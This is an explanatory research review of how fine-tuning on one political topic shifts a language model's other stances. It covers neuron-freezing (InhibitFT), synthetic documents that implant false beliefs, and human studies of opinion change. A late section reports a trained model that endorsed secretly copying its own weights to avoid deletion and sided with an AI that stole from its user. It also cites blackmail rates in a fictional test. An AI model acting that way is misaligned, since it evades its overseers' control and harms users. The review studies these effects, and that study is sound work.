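Zhang and colleagues checked the labels with activation patching, which means copying activations from one model into another to see what they do. They gave a question to a right-trained copy and recorded the activations of the chosen neurons. They then gave the same question to the original model, which leans left on most topics, and replaced only those neurons' activations with the recorded ones while it wrote its answer.

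Patching the general neurons moved the original model to the right across the topics. Patching the neurons specific to one topic mainly moved the model's stance on that topic. Its stances on other topics shifted slightly, which the researchers attribute to overlap between the topics in the data. They found the same pattern in all four models. They also used two public political quizzes, the Political Compass and an ideologies test from IDRlabs.

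This is good evidence that the general neurons can change a model's stance on many topics, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning on one topic affects the others mainly through them. Testing that requires freezing those neurons during training and measuring how much spillover remains.

### Training around them

Fine-tuning computes a gradient for each weight, which determines the direction and size of its next adjustment. InhibitFT, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, sets the gradient to zero for the output weights and biases of the general neurons, so these never change. The topic-specific neurons and the 95% of neurons that belong to neither group train as usual.

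The researchers trained each model on right-leaning answers about one topic and measured its stance on the other five. Their measure of spillover, the cross-topic error, is

R = √( Σ (S_after − S_before)² ÷ 5 ),

where S is the stance on one of the five other topics, from −1 to 1. An error of zero would mean complete confinement, at least between topics. As a control, they also froze randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters.

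| Topic of training | Ordinary fine-tuning | InhibitFT | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.847 | 0.433 | 0.907 |
| Race | 0.517 | 0.278 | 0.717 |
| Economy | 0.682 | 0.439 | 0.717 |
| Immigration | 0.679 | 0.479 | 0.691 |
| Gender | 0.499 | 0.396 | 0.514 |
| Science | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.577 |

InhibitFT roughly halved the error after training on crime or race, but lowered it by only 8% after training on science. The average error over the six topics fell from 0.629 to 0.422 points of stance, a reduction of 33%. Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of 20.6% for this model, but they seem to have written the difference of 0.207 points as a percentage.

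The same calculation gives these averages for all four models.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | InhibitFT | Random neurons frozen | Fall in points | Fall as a share | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.629 | 0.422 | 0.687 | 0.207 | 33% | 20.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.379 | 0.227 | 0.379 | 0.152 | 40% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.517 | 0.318 | 0.511 | 0.199 | 38% | 19.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.559 | 0.361 | 0.549 | 0.198 | 35% | 19.8% |

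The reported percentage matches the fall in points for three of the models, but matches neither calculation for Llama-3.2-3B. The method works better than the headline figure of 20% suggests, but it still leaves 60% to 67% of the error.

There is strong evidence that InhibitFT has an effect. It had a lower error than ordinary fine-tuning in all 24 combinations of model and topic. Freezing random neurons made little difference on average, so freezing an arbitrary 5% of neurons would not have worked as well. A stricter control would freeze neurons that are as active as the general neurons but score low on the political comparison.

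Individual results are less certain. Freezing random neurons in Llama-3.1-8B raised the error after training on race by 0.200, about as much as InhibitFT lowers the error on average. That result may be due to chance, since the random control stayed within about 0.07 of ordinary fine-tuning in the other 23 cases. But several of InhibitFT's smaller gains, such as 0.042 for science, are also within that range.

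Zhang and colleagues also report that the models' stance on the trained topic still shifted as much as it does under ordinary fine-tuning. This matters because a method that merely weakened the training would also reduce spillover. They show this result in charts, but their tables of scores cover only the other topics, so it is hard to say how much each model's stance on the trained topic changed for a given amount of spillover.

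### Why so much spillover remains

A neuron's activation can change even when its weights are frozen, because it also depends on the output of the layers below, which continue to train. Most of the political neurons are in the upper layers, so much of the model below them can change. After fine-tuning on crime, a general neuron with frozen weights could become more active on a question about race and make the answer more right-wing.

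Training can also change other shared parts of the model. These include neurons that score highly for five of the six topics, neurons that just missed the threshold, and the attention weights, which control how the model combines information from different tokens.

For Llama-3.1-8B trained on crime, raising the threshold, which freezes more neurons, reduced the error only up to a point. The error fell from 0.608 at a threshold of 2.5% to 0.433 at 5% and 0.423 at 7.5%, then rose to 0.703 at 25%. The rise is harder to explain, because if the general neurons cause the spillover, freezing more of them should reduce it further, or at least do no harm. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a looser threshold no longer separates the two kinds of neuron. Topic-specific neurons are then frozen too, and the training has to change the stance on crime through whatever neurons are left.

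All the InhibitFT experiments used right-leaning training answers. A developer who wants a model to support a $17 minimum wage would use left-leaning answers instead, on models that already lean left. The method may work equally well in that direction, but when Graham and colleagues mixed ordinary answers into their training data, much more of the left-leaning spillover survived than of the right-leaning spillover.

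### What the error score leaves out

The cross-topic error measures only how far the other stances moved, so a justified movement raises it as much as an unjustified one. Suppose a developer trains a model on economic questions, and the links between the model's own views imply a shift of 0.2 on immigration and none on the other four topics. A model that makes only this shift has an error of √(0.04 ÷ 5), or about 0.09, and ranks below a model that doesn't make the shift and has an error of zero.

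The formula would need only a small change to correct this. If u is the shift that the links imply for a topic, on the same scale as the stance, the error becomes

R* = √( Σ (S_after − S_before − u)² ÷ 5 ).

The model that makes the justified shift now has an error of zero, and the model that does not shift has an error of 0.09. Zhang and colleagues' score is the special case in which u is zero for every topic, which amounts to assuming that no topic bears on another. Preservation scores in factual editing also reward unchanged answers, but researchers first work out which facts the edit should not change.

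Squaring and averaging also hide which stances moved. The error for crime under InhibitFT is 0.433, which could mean that all five other stances moved by 0.433, or that four didn't move and the fifth moved by 0.97, almost half the scale. A developer whose contract requires neutrality on immigration would want to know how far that stance moved.

The confinement score doesn't measure changes of view within a topic. A model trained on the minimum wage could also change its views on taxing the wealthy and on a universal basic income, which are under the same topic in IdeoINST, and still get a perfect score.

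The wording of the prompts also affects what the scores measure. Chen and colleagues asked the models for a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology", though they allowed a neutral one. Zhang and colleagues told the models to write from a leaning perspective and make sure an evaluator could infer it, and their judge, GPT-4o-mini, could label an answer only left or right. Their scores therefore show which side a model takes when told to take one. After training on crime, a model might lean right on immigration in this test but still answer ordinary users even-handedly. The test could also miss a change that users would notice, such as a model that used to set out both sides and now argues for one, if it still picks the same side when told to choose.

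### Crime, race and the same question

Zhang and colleagues don't check whether a model's views are consistent with one another after InhibitFT. They do score its answers for grammar and relevance to the question, and neither score changes much. The relevance test uses natural language inference, a standard task in which a program decides whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They apply it to a question and its answer, but it could also be applied to pairs of answers from the same model to look for contradictions between topics.

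One of their examples suggests it might find some. To illustrate the training data on crime, they give a question about whether the criminal justice system treats Black people less fairly than white people. The left-leaning answer is that it does, and that disparities in arrests, sentencing and the use of force point to systemic bias. The right-leaning answer is that some cases may be unfair, but that people should avoid generalising and judge each case on its evidence.

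A developer could train Llama-3.1-8B on the right-leaning crime answers while keeping its stance on race at −0.78, which is well to the left. One of the left-leaning race answers that Chen and colleagues print says that systemic racism can permeate all aspects of society, including employers' decisions. A model with both views would decline to generalise about the courts while generalising about every institution around them. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, since the crime answer admits that unfair treatment occurs and the race answer is hedged. A person could hold both by arguing that courts have safeguards that employers lack. But the model would have learnt no such argument, and would hold both views because the developer treated crime and race as separate topics.

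The question about the courts is as much about race as about crime, so it could appear in the tests for both. No model could then do well on it in both tests, because the crime test would reward the new answer and the race test the old one. Chen and colleagues addressed part of this problem by removing questions that also touched on another topic before training, although they kept them for the evaluation. Zhang and colleagues don't mention doing the same, and their example of training data includes the question about the courts. If many such questions remained, training on crime directly taught some of the movement on race that was counted as spillover. Crime produced the largest error under ordinary fine-tuning in three of the four models, as one would expect if its questions overlapped most with other topics, though there could be other reasons.

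Zhang and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2025 version that fine-tuning on a political topic affects a model's stance on "unrelated topics". They changed this to "broad topics" in the abstract published with the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. The new wording is more accurate, because crime and race are plainly related. It also weakens the case for counting every shift between them as a fault, but the method still aims to reduce shifts across topics.

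### When a developer wants exactly this

A developer could reply that this criticism judges the method by a standard it wasn't meant to meet. InhibitFT is a tool for changing one stance and leaving the others alone, and whoever uses it has decided that the others should stay. Terry observes that someone steering a model would probably prefer to train it within a narrow domain without also training it on everything associated with the data. The developer may have tested the old answers or promised them to a customer, or may think they are right.

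The reply is stronger if most spillover is unjustified, as the experiments with economics answers suggest. If so, treating all spillover as error is a fair approximation, and blocking all of it does much more good than harm. The developer can then restore the few justified changes by adding examples of them to the training data. For instance, a developer training a model to favour a $17 minimum wage could write new answers on tax credits that account for the higher wage, and freeze the general neurons so that the model's views on gun laws don't change.

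This is a sensible way to work, but it has two problems. Someone has to decide which linked views should change, and that difficulty is what made opinions harder to edit than facts. The reply also defends a deliberate choice about where the change should stop, whereas with InhibitFT this depends on how the neurons happen to divide into general and topic-specific ones. InhibitFT partly blocks a link between crime and race that runs through general neurons, whether the link is a stereotype or a sound inference, because the activation difference score doesn't distinguish the two. The developer gets less spillover of both kinds and can't tell from the error which kind was removed.

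Even a developer who clearly prefers locality has to decide whether the answer to the question about the courts belongs to the stance being changed or to the ones being kept.

### Other ways to limit the movement

Researchers have tried simpler and quite different approaches, but few have measured whether these shift stances on other political topics. The easiest is to dilute the political answers with ordinary ones, and the results conflict. Graham and colleagues had some success with this on right-leaning answers. Chen and colleagues combined 1,000 answers about gender with the 52,000 general instructions of the Alpaca dataset, and Llama-2-7B's stances on the economy, immigration and race still moved substantially. The Alpaca data alone also moved the model somewhat to the left, so data that look neutral can still shift a model's stances. The two studies differ in models, topics and measures,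 and either could be the exception. InhibitFT and dilution could also be combined, since InhibitFT restricts which weights change and dilution changes the training data.

A developer could also leave the weights unchanged and steer the model as it writes. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) computes a separate steering vector, a direction in the model's activations, for each ideological axis. The method collects activations from left-leaning and right-leaning prompts on one axis, trains a simple classifier to tell them apart, and uses the classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, as the vector. Adding the vector to the activations, or subtracting it, should move the model along that axis. However, if the vectors for economic and social issues point in similar directions, moving the model along one axis also moves it along the other. The large overlap between neurons that Zhang and colleagues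 found gives some reason to expect this. A developer could easily check beforehand by measuring the angle between the two vectors.

How well a stance stays put depends on the stance as well as on the method. In *PReSS*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2026) measure how stable a model's political stances are when it faces arguments against them. When they prompted or fine-tuned models to adopt the opposite ideology, unstable stances changed more readily than stable ones. A developer could therefore test the other stances for stability before training on the minimum wage, and protect the unstable ones with extra examples. But a stance's stability doesn't show whether it should change. A stable stance on tax credits might stay the same when it ought to change, and an unstable one on gun laws might change for no reason.

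A test for fit between views could borrow from *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026), which studies a different kind of edit, one that changes the position a model attributes to a named person, such as a politician's view on abortion. The judge in that study checks the evidence the model offers for the new position, but not whether the position is true. It gives a lower mark to an answer that states the new position and then cites evidence against it than to one whose sourced evidence supports it throughout. This checks the fit within a single answer. To test a confined stance on crime, an evaluator would need to ask about crime and race in the same conversation and have the judge compare the reasons the model gives for its views on each.

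## Training on stated opinions and training on implanted facts

A developer who wants a model to favour a $17 minimum wage could train it on answers that endorse one, or on text that states as settled fact that a $17 minimum would eliminate few jobs. The second method leaves the model to infer what Congress should do. Comparing the two helps explain why training a model on one opinion can change its others.

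Let F be the claim that a $17 minimum wage would eliminate few jobs, A the view that Congress should adopt it, and S the view that states should raise their own minimum wages. Suppose the model starts with a credence of 0.4 in both F and A, and its credence in each is 0.7 if the other is right and 0.2 if the other is wrong. Its credence in S is 0.8 if F is right and 0.4 if F is wrong. Training that raises F by 0.5, to 0.9, should then raise S by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Training that raises A to 0.9 raises F by only 0.25, to 0.65, so it should raise S by 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, assuming that A affects S only through F. These figures are invented, but in general training on the opinion moves S less because it makes F only somewhat more likely.

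If most spillover came from evidential links between beliefs, implanted facts should spread to the views they support at least as readily as stated opinions do. A stated opinion could justifiably spread further only if training on it also changed something else, such as the model's values.

### How documents implant a fact

In synthetic document fine-tuning, a developer trains a model on thousands of machine-written documents that all treat a particular claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then lists types of document, such as news articles and textbook chapters, writes many documents of each type and revises them. The researchers fine-tune a finished chat model to predict this text, much as it learnt to predict web pages in its initial training.

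One implanted claim is that cakes bake best at 450°F, instead of the usual 350°F. The researchers train the model on 40,000 synthetic documents about this claim, each about 500 tokens long. They also mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages and start each synthetic document with a short tag that is excluded from the training loss. Without these two steps, the model tends to mention the claim when answering unrelated questions, which is itself a crude form of spillover.

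A developer who used this method for the minimum wage would change the model's opinion by training it on a forecast about job losses. If the forecast turned out to be wrong, every user who asked about them would get a wrong answer.

### Political conversations and factual documents

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, compares training on stated opinions with training on implanted facts. In one experiment, the researchers trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The shift was smaller on broad questions about worldview than on direct political questions, so it shrank with distance in meaning, but it also affected a practical task that tests for gender bias. In the other experiment, they trained models on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. This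 changed the sentiment of answers on the same subjects, but not answers to loosely related questions or behaviour in practical tasks. The researchers conclude that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than implanted facts do.

The evidential explanation predicts the opposite of this result, which fits better with the persona explanation from Marks and colleagues. Under that explanation, a conversation in which the Assistant expresses conservative views is evidence about everything else the Assistant might say or do, whereas a report on poultry sheds is evidence only about the sheds.

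The result is weaker evidence against the evidential explanation than it looks, though, because that explanation predicts changes only in the views that a fact supports. If a question has little to do with factory farming, the answer should stay the same. Unchanged answers can't be counted against the explanation without knowing how strongly the model connected the facts with the questions before training.

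Facts also lead to action only when combined with values. Someone who learns that hens suffer in cages, but doesn't care about hens, has no reason to plan a different menu. A stated preference changes the value directly, so a perfectly coherent agent might act on preferences more readily than on facts. This could justify some of the difference between the two experiments. It wouldn't justify, for example, a conversation about taxes affecting a gender-bias task.

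The effect of training on stated answers does not always weaken on more distant topics, either. When Graham and colleagues trained a model on pseudoscientific answers about food, its answers on history and archaeology became more credulous by 0.87, almost as much as its answers on health (0.88). Pseudoscience about food consists largely of factual claims, so the question-and-answer form of the training data may matter more than whether the content is fact or opinion.

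### How far an implanted fact reaches

The workshop result would also be unsurprising if implanted facts were always shallow, something the model repeats when asked and otherwise ignores. Slocum and colleagues tested for this by implanting 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. They used three tests of what they call generality:

- Downstream tasks: the model does a job to which the claim is relevant, such as writing the code for a smart oven.
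- Causal implications: it answers a question about a consequence of the claim, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs, without any mention of the claim.
- Fermi estimates: it makes a rough calculation that depends on the claim at several removes, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens, which wear out faster at higher temperatures.

The document-trained models used the implanted claims in all three, though the most blatantly false claims did less well in the downstream tasks. A model that learnt a false law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit, the weight-editing method that rarely updated linked facts on RippleEdits, mostly failed here too.

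A convincing prompt made the claim generalize about as well as training on the documents did, but the claim held up less well when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while most document-trained models kept it. This suggests that training on documents can change more than a model's answers to direct questions, even without examples of the assistant stating the claim.

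These tests somewhat overstate how well the method works. The description used to generate the documents already includes likely consequences of the claim, so the documents may have taught the model some of the consequences being tested. The judge also skipped ambiguous answers, so the results leave out cases where the claim made no clear difference. And all the claims are isolated facts. Slocum and colleagues say they did not test connected systems of belief or normative beliefs, and political opinions are normative and connected to other beliefs.

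Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, avoid the first of these problems. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about as many as 10,000 false facts, placing the relevant fact in the prompt before each document. They then prompted the model with a new fact that no training document had mentioned, and measured how often its answers used the fact without citing the prompt as the source. On direct questions, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. On causal questions and Fermi estimates, the model used most kinds of new fact nearly as often as separate models that were each trained on documents about one of those facts. It had not been given the consequences of the new facts, so it must have worked them out itself.

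However, the new fact was in the prompt, which also made linked facts easier to update in tests by Cohen and colleagues. Challenges also overturned the belief more easily than they did in the separately trained models.

### Claims that make others more likely

Most of these consequences follow fairly directly from the claim. Evidence for an opinion is usually less directly connected to it, and an experiment on two small Llama-3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, comes closer to that case. The experimenter implanted three false claims: wrong instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and that the results of mathematical expressions depend on one's location. The experiment tested each claim with 20 statements that the claim made more likely, their negations, and 20 unrelated statements. For instance, the discovery of a planet makes it more likely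 that schools have updated their science curricula. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, estimated how strongly the model represented each statement as true before and after training. The table gives the average changes.

| Implanted claim | Model size | The claim itself | Statements it supports | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking instructions | 3 billion | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
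| Baking instructions | 8 billion | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3 billion | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Dwarf planet | 8 billion | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Location-dependent mathematics | 3 billion | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Location-dependent mathematics | 8 billion | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

The 3-billion model moved in the expected direction on the supported statements for all three claims. The larger model did so only for mathematics, although it had learnt the baking instructions, moving by 0.38 on them. The planet claim is a poor test because both models already rated it as probably true (0.94 and 0.85), so their ratings had little room to rise.

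Even where the shift is in the right direction, it doesn't look much like inference. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, so if one rises, the other should fall by the same amount. In the smaller model, the baking statements rose by 0.27, but their negations fell by only 0.06. The two averages added up to 0.88 before training and 1.09 afterwards. Some of this error may come from the probe, whose output isn't a true credence, but there is little evidence here that the model recalculated what followed.

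The ratings also showed signs of general blurring. Related statements with very high or very low starting values moved most, usually towards the middle. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between plainly true and plainly false statements narrowed from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. It stayed at 0.88 after training on ordinary dialogue but fell to 0.75 after training on mathematical reasoning, so false content isn't the only possible cause. The smaller model's ratings of unrelated statements also changed, while the larger model's mostly stayed the same.

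Sutradhar and Roger found similar damage when they asked models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional. Models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real ones from famous fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, and from names the researchers had made up. A fact about baking gives no reason to be less sure that Hogwarts is fictional. Implanting facts can therefore also cause unjustified spillover, and an evaluator who checked only whether other answers changed would mistake that spillover for evidence of inference.

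### A claim about moral persons

Another experiment used a claim that is partly about values. The experimenter trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 documents reporting that in 2027 a research consortium had classified 11 advanced AI systems as moral persons, whose interests others must take into account. The model scored highly on several of the tests from Slocum and colleagues.

The model's behaviour changed in only some settings. On 50 questions about an AI system that had stolen from its user and said it deserved payment for degrading work, the share of answers that sided with the AI rose from almost nothing to 38%. Putting the claim in the prompt raised that share further. In long conversations about the welfare of AI systems, the model called itself a moral person and endorsed secretly copying its own weights to avoid deletion. But it behaved much like the original model in most of the workplace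 scenarios, such as one about deleting a long-running AI service that had said it wanted to continue.

The claim should matter in the deletion scenario, because deleting such a system is a serious act if it is a moral person. But the experimenter noticed that the model seldom used the claim unless the conversation contained a reminder of the documents, such as the year 2027 or the phrase "long-horizon". The model also applied the classification to itself, although the documents covered 11 other systems and it had no good reason to think it was like them. The experimenter ran each scenario only about five times per model, which limits how much one can conclude.

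A high score for depth doesn't guarantee that a claim will affect distantly related decisions. For example, a model with a firm belief about job losses may not use it when a user asks for help with a city budget.

### Variety, amount and format

Differences in the training data could explain much of the gap between the workshop result and the wider effects that Slocum and colleagues found. They kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct instructions used to generate them. More variety hardly affected answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on indirect ones. Training on less varied documents would therefore change answers on the subject itself and leave the rest the same, as in the workshop result, even if the model could draw the further conclusions.

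Models generally learnt implanted claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens, though the least plausible claims needed more. The probability a model gave a claim before training was a good predictor of whether it would learn the claim. A fair comparison between opinions and facts therefore requires that the model has learnt both equally well, which equal numbers of examples don't ensure.

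The document format alone is unlikely to explain why facts spread less than opinions in the workshop experiments, because documents seem to teach facts at least as well as conversations do. Slocum and colleagues also implanted facts through invented conversations between a user and an assistant. Training only on the assistant's replies, the usual practice, worked less well than documents, but training on both sides of the conversation worked equally well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) converted documents about Anthropic's Claude models into conversations with the same content. The documents were better at teaching facts, with a smaller advantage on open-ended questions. The researchers suggest that a model can learn from a conversation that the claims in it are true, but can also learn that the assistant makes things up when asked about the subject. Format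 could still contribute to the difference between facts and opinions, because practical tasks and test questions look more like conversations than like news reports.

A sixth result bears on whether the model weighs the documents as evidence. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite real institutions, invented ones or none, and this made no difference to how well the claims took hold. A reader weighing evidence would trust a claim from a real institution more than an unsourced one. However, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that appeals to trusted institutions were especially effective in its documents, so the question isn't settled.

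### Documents about the assistant

Brazilek and Tidmarsh also provide the clearest case of training on documents generalizing further than training on answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B either on documents that associate concern for animals with good results or on questions with compassionate answers. On a test of 26 new situations involving animals, the document-trained model scored 76.8% and the answer-trained model scored 40.4%. The documents presented animal welfare as something that competent institutions take into account, and contained no instructions to care about animals.

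However, the documents supplied 27 times as many tokens as the answers (5.12 million compared with 0.19 million). The advantage also faded with further training on ordinary instructions. After 2,500 examples the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 they were 52.2% and 51.7%, too close to tell apart.

In a separate comparison, a model trained on documents about animals also became more compassionate towards people than one trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned people. One could defend this spread as evidential, since most reasons for caring about an animal's pain apply to a person's. Tests of power-seeking and of resistance to harmful requests showed no significant change.

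Many of these documents reported that AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest naturally develop empathy for other creatures. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that these documents had a larger effect on compassion than documents that left AI out. Kutasov and colleagues used similar material, combining documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have with stories about well-behaved AI systems. This cut the rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

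Such documents show the model what kind of assistant it is, as a conversation does, so the persona explanation predicts that their effects will spread widely. It also predicts that the effects of documents about factory farming or the gig economy will not. The evidential explanation does not predict this contrast. On balance, the results count only moderately against evidential links as the main source of political spillover, because Slocum and colleagues show that implanted facts can have far-reaching effects, and no experiment here compares facts and opinions with equal amounts of text, on the same subject and in the same model.

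The minimum wage would suit such an experiment. A researcher could write one set of documents reporting that a $17 minimum eliminates few jobs and another reporting that the assistant supports a $17 minimum, then write a set of conversations for each point. All four sets would have the same number of tokens. Before training, the researcher would ask the model how strongly it connected job losses with state minimum wages and with gun laws. After training, the researcher would check that each set had taught its point equally well. If spillover comes mainly from the model treating what it learned as evidence, both sets about jobs should move its views on state minimum wages at least as far as the sets about the assistant do, and none of the four should move its views on guns much. If spillover comes mainly from the model inferring what kind of character the assistant is, the two sets about the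 assistant should also move its views on guns. The documents would be cheap to produce, since Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 to generate a full set for one claim.

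## People who are persuaded on one issue

Political scientists have tested whether people who change their minds about one issue then change their other opinions too. A voter persuaded by an article to support a $17 minimum wage might also revise her views on tax credits and gun laws, or leave them unchanged. What people do shows whether a confined change of opinion is unusual, though it doesn't settle what coherence requires.

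### Going together and moving together

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, distinguished two ways opinions can be tied together. Static constraint is how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others at a given moment. For example, someone who opposes expanding Social Security, the US public pension scheme, probably also opposes sharply progressive income taxes. Dynamic constraint is the probability that a change in one opinion would, from the person's point of view, require a change in another. Static constraint can be high without dynamic constraint if people picked up both opinions from the same party and never connected them.

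Converse thought that logic explains little of the constraint in political opinions. Nobody can consistently want the government to spend more, collect less and improve its budget balance. Yet Americans who favoured more welfare services tended to insist more on tax cuts. Broad values, such as a belief in the survival of the fittest, tie more opinions together than logic does, and social influences tie together even more. A few people work out a package of views, which everyone else receives whole. They learn which views go together, but often not why. Converse expected most Americans to know that communists were atheists, but doubted that more than a quarter would even try to explain the connection.

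A set of opinions can seem logical only because it is familiar. The Shakers prized labour-saving devices and built a prototype of the washing machine. Visitors who knew the Amish expected the Shakers to dislike machinery as the Amish did, because both sects dressed plainly and had withdrawn from the world.

### Four newspaper articles

To test dynamic constraint, a researcher needs something that changes one opinion and has no direct bearing on the others. Major events rarely meet this condition. A terrorist attack, for example, can change views on both policing and immigration. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) randomly assigned newspaper opinion articles to participants in three samples. These were 3,001 workers from Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks; 2,524 people recruited through Lucid, a supplier of survey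 respondents; and an "elite" sample of 2,181 congressional staffers, journalists, political professionals and finance workers.

Each person read one of four articles, except those in the control group, who read none. One article opposed paying for transport infrastructure out of taxes, and another was Senator Rand Paul's case for a 14.5% flat tax. The third proposed that veterans buy private insurance instead of relying on a government department, and the fourth defended Wall Street. Everyone then answered four questions on each of the four topics. All four articles criticized government spending or regulation, so a reader who drew that general lesson from one could apply it to the other three topics.

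The table gives the average correlations between answers and the average effects of the articles in standard deviations. The last column gives the effect on other topics as a share of the effect on the article's own topic, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Sample | Correlation within a topic | Correlation between topics | Effect on the article's topic | Effect on other topics | Share carried over |
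|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.004 | 0.8% (−8.1% to 8.7%) |
| Elite | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 6.4% (−25.7% to 26.2%) |
| Lucid | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.245 | −0.02 | −9.4% (−24% to 5%) |

With the three samples pooled, the share is 1.4% (−8% to 6%). Of the 48 effects on the articles' own topics, 39 were statistically significant. Of the 144 effects on other topics, nine were significant, compared with about seven expected by chance, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. When Coppock and Green questioned people again after 10 days and after a month, the effect on the articles' own topics was smaller but still present, and there was still no effect on other topics.

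The elite respondents' opinions on different topics correlated much more strongly than other people's did, but changing their opinion on one topic didn't change their opinions on others either. Coppock and Green find this puzzling, because if elites don't apply what they learn about one issue to another, something else must have made their opinions correlate.

The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it looks from the averages. If the elite correlation of 0.22 arose entirely because opinions on one topic cause opinions on another, roughly 22% of a change should carry over. The elite interval extends to 26.2%, so the experiment can't rule this out. The pooled interval is much narrower, but mostly because of the MTurk and Lucid samples, where opinions on different topics hardly correlated, so there was little constraint to detect.

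Still, finding no spillover is more informative than finding some. In their supplementary materials (2020), Coppock and Green list 32 causal diagrams of how an article, two opinions and an underlying belief system might be connected. Only three fit a case in which the article changes only the opinion on its own topic, and the change does not pass through the belief system in any of them. If both opinions change, 17 diagrams fit, and the change passes through the belief system in only eight. The article might have affected both opinions directly. Fine-tuning that changes two opinions might likewise have affected both directly.

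### Closer links

The four topics are only loosely related, so Coppock and Green also studied more closely related opinions. They asked 1,087 people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For a random half, the question specified employers "who have deeply held religious convictions". These words raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.41 points in a replication with 2,954 people.

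Respondents also answered four questions about local officials with religious objections to same-sex marriage, a constitutional ban on such marriages, football coaches who lead prayers, and compulsory prayer in schools. Answers to the five questions correlated with one another at 0.3 to 0.7, but the added words had almost no effect on the other four. Only one of the eight estimates from the two surveys was statistically significant. In the replication, people who had read about religious employers were 3.8 percentage points less willing to excuse the officials, the opposite of the expected effect.

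But this experiment may not have changed anyone's mind. The extra words change the question as well as the considerations it brings to mind. Someone who has always thought that religious employers deserve an exemption and other employers don't would agree with one version and reject the other. That person would have no reason to answer differently about school prayer.

For their third study, Coppock and Green reanalysed and repeated an experiment by Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White on income inequality. Everyone saw a graph of the same data. In one version, the vertical axis ran from 0 to 100 and the rise in inequality looked slight. In the other, the axis covered only the range of the data and the rise looked dramatic. The dramatic graph increased the share of people who believed that inequality had risen, by 26 percentage points in the original and 23 in the replication. It also lowered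 scores on a scale of how far people regard the economic system as justified, by 0.18 standard deviations (standard error 0.10) in the original and 0.07 (standard error 0.07) in the replication.

Neither drop is statistically significant, and Coppock and Green count the study as further evidence against dynamic constraint. But both drops are in the direction we would expect if beliefs about inequality and unfairness were linked. Their average, weighted toward the more precise estimate, is −0.10, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.01, so a small real effect is quite possible. A small effect may also be all we should expect, because someone who thinks incomes have diverged for good reasons can accept the graph without thinking the system less fair.

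A further weakness, which Coppock and Green mention, is that the people persuaded by an article or graph may be those whose opinions are least connected, which would make them easier to persuade. People with tightly connected opinions might not change their minds on the first issue, so the experiment couldn't show how such a change would affect their other opinions. The inequality study partly addresses this problem because its graph changed so many people's beliefs.

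### Evidence that other opinions do move

Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, did find that changing one attitude also changed others. They ran two experiments, with 3,004 and 2,999 Americans, after pilot studies with 2,788. They first measured many attitudes and drew a network in which closely related attitudes sit near each other. From this network they predicted, and registered in advance, which attitudes would change if one did. Days or weeks later, they changed participants' attitudes to terrorism, crime or banking. Other attitudes typically changed more the closer they were to the target in the network.

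These changes were small. In an interview (Grossmann 2022, *How we connect our political beliefs*), Mark Brandt described them as secondary effects of persuasion that was itself not strong. The disagreement with Coppock and Green is therefore narrower than it appears. The average change across all other topics can be close to zero while the most closely connected attitudes move a little, and a network helps to identify those attitudes. Brandt's simulations also show that an attitude may not move even if its connection to the changed one is real, because its connections to other attitudes keep it stable.

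A canvassing experiment looks like a stronger exception. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, measured the effects of a campaign in which 56 canvassers talked with 501 voters in South Florida for about 10 minutes each. The conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people by more than Americans' prejudice against gay people fell, on average, between 1998 and 2012. The effect lasted at least three months, and support for a law against discrimination also rose. Coppock and Green write that the canvassing changed opinions on gay rights too, and they treat it as an interesting exception to the usual pattern.

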